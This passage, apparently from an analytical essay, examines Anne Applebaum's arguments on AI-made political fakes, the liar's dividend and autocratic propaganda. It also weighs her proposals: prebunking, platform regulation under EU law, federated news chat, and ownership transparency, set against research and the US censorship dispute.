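Fakes can also do damage by making people doubt what is real. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a person can benefit by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at one of her campaign stops. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own photographs. Doubters pointed out that the crowd was not reflected in the side of Harris's plane, but the plane was angled away from it (Atlantic Council, 2024).

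If any recording might be fake, a ruler can make people doubt what happened without making up a story. This is closer to the fire hose of falsehoods than to a deepfake that fools people. The tactic is older than deepfakes, however. Yala News did not need AI to post claims that the Russian massacre of civilians at Bucha was staged.

It is unclear how much AI adds. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment in which people who saw deepfakes found all kinds of media less credible, even after learning that the clips were fake. They also cite limited evidence that politicians can benefit from calling real material fake. But they find little sign that AI has made people doubt information in general, and suggest that people may turn to sources they already trust. That would protect people who trust a good newspaper, but not those who trust a politician who calls real material fake.

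### Do autocrats gain the most?

Foreign actors were responsible for 20% of the incidents in the panel's count, while candidates and parties were responsible for 25%. Almost half had no known source, so the real shares could be quite different. Still, the figures don't suggest that AI in elections is used mainly by foreign actors, and some of those foreign actors may not have worked for autocracies.

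Elected leaders and their supporters share AI fakes too. Trump reposted a fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, and Democrats posted fake photographs of his arrest. Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives both examples and says that Trump and his allies repeatedly promoted AI-made memes and deepfakes. Many such images are not meant to fool anyone. *Generative Propaganda*, a study based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because they wanted to persuade people without running legal risks. Labeling images like these as AI-made would do little to weaken their effect as propaganda.

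Applebaum has long argued that Americans actively take part in this. In her 2024 essay, she writes that Trump's movement also wants people to believe that nothing they see is true. She adds that its messages are hard to tell apart from those of its foreign amplifiers. She quotes Renée DiResta, who helped lead a project that tracked false claims about the 2020 election. DiResta's team had worried about Russian and Chinese campaigns, but found that the most persistent source of claims about fraud was the American president.

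By October 2025 Applebaum was making a similar charge against the government itself. The abstract of *The Pentagon's Preferred Propaganda Model* (Applebaum, 2025) accuses the Trump administration of trying to "muddle reality—and create apathy", aims she had previously attributed to Putin's Russia. The abstract doesn't mention AI, so it is evidence of what she thinks about the administration's propaganda, not about AI-made images.

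Autocracies do have one advantage that elected politicians lack. China can use AI to write fluent English and post it on American platforms. AI translation could help foreigners reach Chinese readers too, but China's firewall keeps out most of their replies.

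## What does she want democracies and platforms to do, and would it work?

Applebaum wants democratic governments to expose foreign propaganda early, make outrage less profitable online, and close the loopholes that let autocrats hide money in the West. She doesn't want democracies to build firewalls of their own. When she called for regulating the internet in 2024, she told the National Constitution Center that she didn't mean censoring it. She rarely ties her proposals to AI, but AI makes some of them harder to carry out because it lets propagandists replace a lost website or account more cheaply.

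### Exposing campaigns early

Applebaum sees more promise in prebunking, which means warning the public about a false story or a manipulation technique before it spreads, than in fact-checking. Fact-checkers tend to respond late, and Ellen Bork's review *Applebaum discusses authoritarian threat to democracies in Autocracy, Inc* quotes her complaint that by then "the falsehood has already traveled around the world". Applebaum also thinks Washington has relied too much on the "marketplace of ideas" to sort truth from lies.

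Her main example comes from the Global Engagement Center, a US State Department office that dealt with propaganda outside the United States. In her 2024 essay, Applebaum reports that it had 125 employees and a budget of $61 million, while China and Russia spend many billions on their media networks. The center found that a Russian agency, the African Initiative, was planning to discredit Western health charities, starting with rumours about a new mosquito-borne virus. The center named the project's Russian leader, reported that several employees had come from the Wagner mercenary group, and identified the agency's offices in Mali and Burkina Faso. James Rubin, who ran the center, then talked to reporters in the region so that people would recognise the stories when they appeared.

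Applebaum calls this "a great idea" and notes that dozens of articles described the center's findings. The coverage shows that the warning reached the press, but she gives no evidence that fewer people believed the rumours.

Experiments offer some support for prebunking in general. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran YouTube adverts that explained manipulation techniques such as emotional language. They asked viewers to identify a technique within a day, and the adverts raised the share of correct answers by about 5 percentage points. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey and colleagues (2025) found that explaining how officials keep elections secure reduced belief in fraud in the United States and Brazil. Neither study tested a warning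 about a foreign campaign that had not yet begun.

Training people to spot manipulation can also make them too suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed tests of online games that teach this skill. Players became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Such training could therefore worsen the problem Applebaum describes, since she thinks the fire hose of falsehoods works by making people doubt everything. Warning people about one story, as in the center's approach, probably carries less of this risk, which is a reason to prefer it over general training.

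Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, found that exposure can also help the propagandists. He studied leaked files from the Social Design Agency, the Russian company behind Doppelganger's fake news sites. In *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), he explains that the company had little success to show the Kremlin apart from Western alarm. One of its spreadsheets listed 163 press reports about its work, and a promotional video for Putin's administration mentioned its exposure in the first sentence. Rid concludes that repeated exposure kept the operation going and even strengthened it.

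Rid still thinks researchers and governments should expose such operations, but soberly and to an audience suited to the threat. Perhaps only specialists and platforms need to know about a small network, while newspapers should cover a serious danger. He also wants governments and platforms to take away the operators' websites and accounts, as the US Justice Department did with some Doppelganger sites in 2024. By his standard for exposure, it was reasonable to publicise the African Initiative, because rumours about a virus could keep people away from clinics. But Applebaum cites press coverage as a sign of progress, which is awkward because the Social Design Agency used the same measure to impress the Kremlin.

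Congress let the center's authority expire in December 2024, and in April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had taken over its work. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Applebaum discussed what rebuilding such defences would require in the last episode of a podcast series by the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz (*Disinformation, the Midterms, and the Cost of Looking Away, with Anne Applebaum*, 2026).

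### The censorship dispute

The center's critics accused it of belonging to a network of officials, researchers and companies that suppressed lawful speech. The American government can't ban most false statements, but an official can ask a platform to remove one. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse, and the person who wrote the post may never learn who asked. Researchers who report posts to platforms can add to the pressure, especially if they also work with officials.

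Some of this did happen. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Congress in August 2024 that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed his company to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire. The Election Integrity Partnership, the research project that Renée DiResta helped lead in 2020, also reported posts to platforms. By its own count, the platforms labelled, removed or restricted about a third of the links it sent them. DiResta told Applebaum that the project contacted platforms only occasionally and had no power to make them act.

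The best-known accusation against the project, however, is false. Critics claimed that the Department of Homeland Security had conspired with the researchers to censor 22 million tweets, and the claim got into the Congressional Record. They took the number from the project's final report, where it was the number of tweets the project had collected (21,897,364) to catalogue the most viral rumours about the election. In The New York Times' *Trump Kicks Down the Guardrails* (2024), Applebaum described the campaign against such researchers as a combination of lawsuits, a congressional committee and online harassment. She thought Trump could use the same methods against his other enemies.

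One of the lawsuits, from Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users, reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*. Lower courts had largely sided with the plaintiffs and restricted officials' contacts with platforms. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the lower-court ruling by six votes to three. It held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions they complained about or were likely to cause more. The majority didn't decide whether the government had violated the First Amendment. The three dissenters thought officials had probably coerced Facebook.

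Applebaum (2026), in *The Myth of the “Censorship Industrial Complex”*, writes that a series of court cases "failed, spectacularly, to produce any evidence" of a plot. There is no good evidence of a single coordinated plot, but *Murthy* didn't clear the officials. They did send messages to the platforms, and the justices disagreed about them.

Her claims about the Global Engagement Center are better supported. In 2025 a State Department official, Darren Beattie, requested all records of the center's communications with a long list of people. His successor, Sarah Rogers, later posted some of the records on X. Applebaum says they included about a dozen email exchanges between a center official and the Stanford researchers in the election project, almost all about Russian accounts. They contained no proof that anyone in the Biden administration had censored posts.

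Applebaum has a personal stake in this dispute, because she was on Beattie's list. She had also come under attack over the Global Disinformation Index, whose website listed her as an "adviser". The center had given the index a grant in 2021 for a tool to track online campaigns in East Asia and Europe. In a separate project, the index told advertisers which websites were at risk of publishing false stories, and two conservative organisations it had named sued the center. Applebaum replied that she had not spoken to anyone at the index for several years, didn't know it had a website and "was not advising anyone to censor anyone", but she still received death threats.

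Her reply answers the charge against her, and she says the center's money did not pay for the list. But the center's critics had some reason to object to a government office funding an organisation that was also steering advertisers away from American publications. The free-speech objection is strongest when officials privately press companies to remove posts, and much weaker when the government publishes what it knows about a Russian campaign without removing anything. A new center could avoid much of the dispute by publishing its warnings and disclosing any request it makes to a platform.

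### Changing what platforms reward

Applebaum's larger complaint is about who sets the rules for public debate. In her 2026 interview with Il Bo Live, she said democracies have left this to people whose "objective is to maximise engagement". They make money by keeping users online, angry and often divided. The article's statement that the issue "is not censorship" is the interviewer's wording, but it matches what she said in 2024.

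She suggested then that platforms could show people how their algorithms work, give them some choice over what they see and let them control their own data. She also wanted outrageous material to earn less from advertising. In a 2025 Atlantic article about Elon Musk and Europe, which Butterflies and Wheels' *The oligarchs* quotes at length, she also proposed more transparency in online advertising and better enforcement of campaign-funding laws. In her 2024 essay, she complains that anonymous pro-Russian users can pay X to amplify their posts, but she doesn't propose requiring everyone to use a real name.

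An earlier version of her case drew criticism from people who also want to regulate the platforms. After Applebaum and the writer Peter Pomerantsev published a 2021 essay on reforming the internet, Collins (2021) argued for different priorities in *To Rein in Big Tech, Focus on Privacy, Antitrust and Real Harms*. Privacy and competition law have the advantage of not requiring a regulator to decide what a healthy political conversation looks like.

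It is also uncertain how much a different algorithm would change. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but became no less polarised. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), by contrast, moved hostile partisan posts down people's feeds on X, and users felt slightly warmer towards the other party after ten days. Giving users a choice, as Applebaum suggests, may therefore do less than changing which posts the algorithm favours. But a government that told platforms to demote hostile posts would come much closer to the censorship she says she doesn't want.

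Europe has gone furthest in regulating platforms. Applebaum describes the EU's Digital Services Act as a law to protect minors, make algorithms and targeted advertising more transparent, and ensure that online behaviour follows existing law. Her distinction between regulation and censorship won't satisfy every critic, because the act enforces existing law by making platforms deal with illegal content, and some European countries prohibit speech that is legal in the United States. Large fines may also tempt companies to remove too much.

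Enforcement has been slow. In January 2025 the technology analyst Frederike Kaltheuner told the Carnegie Endowment that outsiders still couldn't verify whether Musk had adjusted X's algorithms to boost the candidates he preferred. DiResta (2025) reports in *Europe's Internet Law Is a Rorschach Test* that later that year the EU shelved an investigation into X until it had finished trade talks with the United States. She objects to parts of the act herself, but regards the slogan "Digital CENSORSHIP Act" as a far-right political tactic.

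In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for failing to meet its transparency obligations on paid blue checkmarks, its advert archive and researchers' access to data. Applebaum had complained about the checkmarks the year before. The Spectator Australia's *America's free-speech war on the EU* (2025) described the fine as a sign that the EU was closer to collapse, which it called a "blessed event".

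The fine doesn't cover how X ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the system that recommends posts. The European Democracy Shield, a separate EU plan against disinformation and foreign interference, doesn't address engagement-based algorithms either, according to *A shield without a sword*, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's interview with the Green politician Alexandra Geese.

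Applebaum expected technology companies to resist fiercely, and the American government has taken their side. It has imposed a visa ban on a European official who helped create the Digital Services Act and sanctioned four Europeans who campaigned for the act or against hate speech. Even so, the Wall Street Journal's *European Leaders See New Dangers in U.S.-Owned Social-Media Companies* (2026) reports that tensions with Washington and alleged Russian meddling are fuelling calls for tighter regulation.

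The EU's AI Act also requires companies to put machine-readable marks in the content their AI systems generate. It requires professional users to disclose deepfakes, with lighter duties for art and satire. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies until February 2027 to start marking content from systems already on the market.

Applebaum doesn't mention such labels in *The New Propaganda War* or in the National Constitution Center interview. They should help with campaigns that obey the law, but a covert operation can use a model that doesn't mark its output. People who get used to labels may also trust an unlabelled fake more. Labels matter little for openly artificial images, and the only instruction about AI that Rid found in Doppelganger's leaked files was to make images of this kind, memes in the style of painters such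 as Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky.

### Building somewhere else to talk

Even with regulation, public debate would remain on privately owned platforms. Applebaum told GZERO Media that very few governments have tried alternatives such as online debates or software that helps people find consensus. In her 2025 conversation with Maria Ressa for the World Justice Project, she asked what such an alternative might look like.

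Ressa described a chat system she is building for news organisations. It uses the Matrix protocol, an open technology for encrypted messaging that the French and German governments also use. Each news organisation would run its own part of the system and keep its own readers' data. A reader logged in through The Atlantic could talk to one logged in through Ressa's site, Rappler, without either organisation sharing its readers' data. No company in the middle would choose which messages people see to keep them scrolling.

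Ressa wants this partly because news sites can't depend on the platforms for readers. She said that after Meta began to choke traffic to news sites in January 2023, they lost between 50% and 85% of it. Rappler launched its chat app at the end of that year. When she spoke, an Indonesian partner was about to start building, and she also had partners in South Africa and Brazil. She called the wider federation "still a dream". Applebaum replied, "Then that's what we should all adopt."

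Money is the obvious difficulty. Ressa admitted that the system makes little or no money, and that people who fund journalism don't care about technology while those who fund technology despise journalism. She thinks democratic governments should have built it, as they would a library or a park. Even with funding, the system would mostly attract people who already read the news. It could give them a better place to argue, but it wouldn't reach people who get their politics from an influencer on X or a Russian-linked video site. Propagandists could also create accounts, so the news organisations would still need moderators.

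### Money and local politics

Applebaum also wants democracies to act on causes that have little to do with the internet. She told the National Constitution Center that about 10% of the world's GDP may be hidden offshore, and that anonymous companies let the owners of that money buy property and influence in democracies. She wants a coalition of countries to end the practice. According to a review in The Moscow Times (2024), her book proposes that companies in Europe and the United States register under the names of their true owners, and that governments close loopholes in private equity. The reviewer calls these ideas "lightly sketched" and notes how much coordination they would need from governments and banks.

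The United States has since moved the other way. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a law that would have made them report their true owners. Applebaum said property companies had also lobbied to keep ownership secret, and any country that allows this secrecy can attract money from countries that don't.

Requiring companies to disclose their true owners could expose some propaganda. Yala News, the Arabic-language outlet that spread Russian stories, was registered at a London mail drop that it shared with 65,000 other companies. A register of true owners would make such outlets easier to investigate, though few readers would check it. It would do less against Doppelganger, because the Social Design Agency, which ran that campaign, worked directly for the Kremlin. As AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, cutting off hidden money should also do less to limit it. The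 stronger argument for these rules is that they would make it harder for autocrats to keep what they steal.

Applebaum advises ordinary citizens to take part in local life. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, she told listeners to join a local party or neighbourhood association and deal with questions such as where to build a bridge or which road to repair first. People who do this meet others who disagree with them, and can base their politics on what they see instead of on a threat someone described on television. In *How to Put Out Democracy's Dumpster Fire*, Applebaum and Pomerantsev (2021) trace the idea to Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who thought American democracy worked in the 1830s because people practised it in townships and associations. Many of those institutions have since declined or disappeared.

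Applebaum offers no evidence that joining an association makes people harder to deceive, and those who join may already be less isolated and less cynical. Local knowledge is most useful when people can check a claim for themselves, as residents can with a damaged bridge but not with a laboratory in Ukraine.
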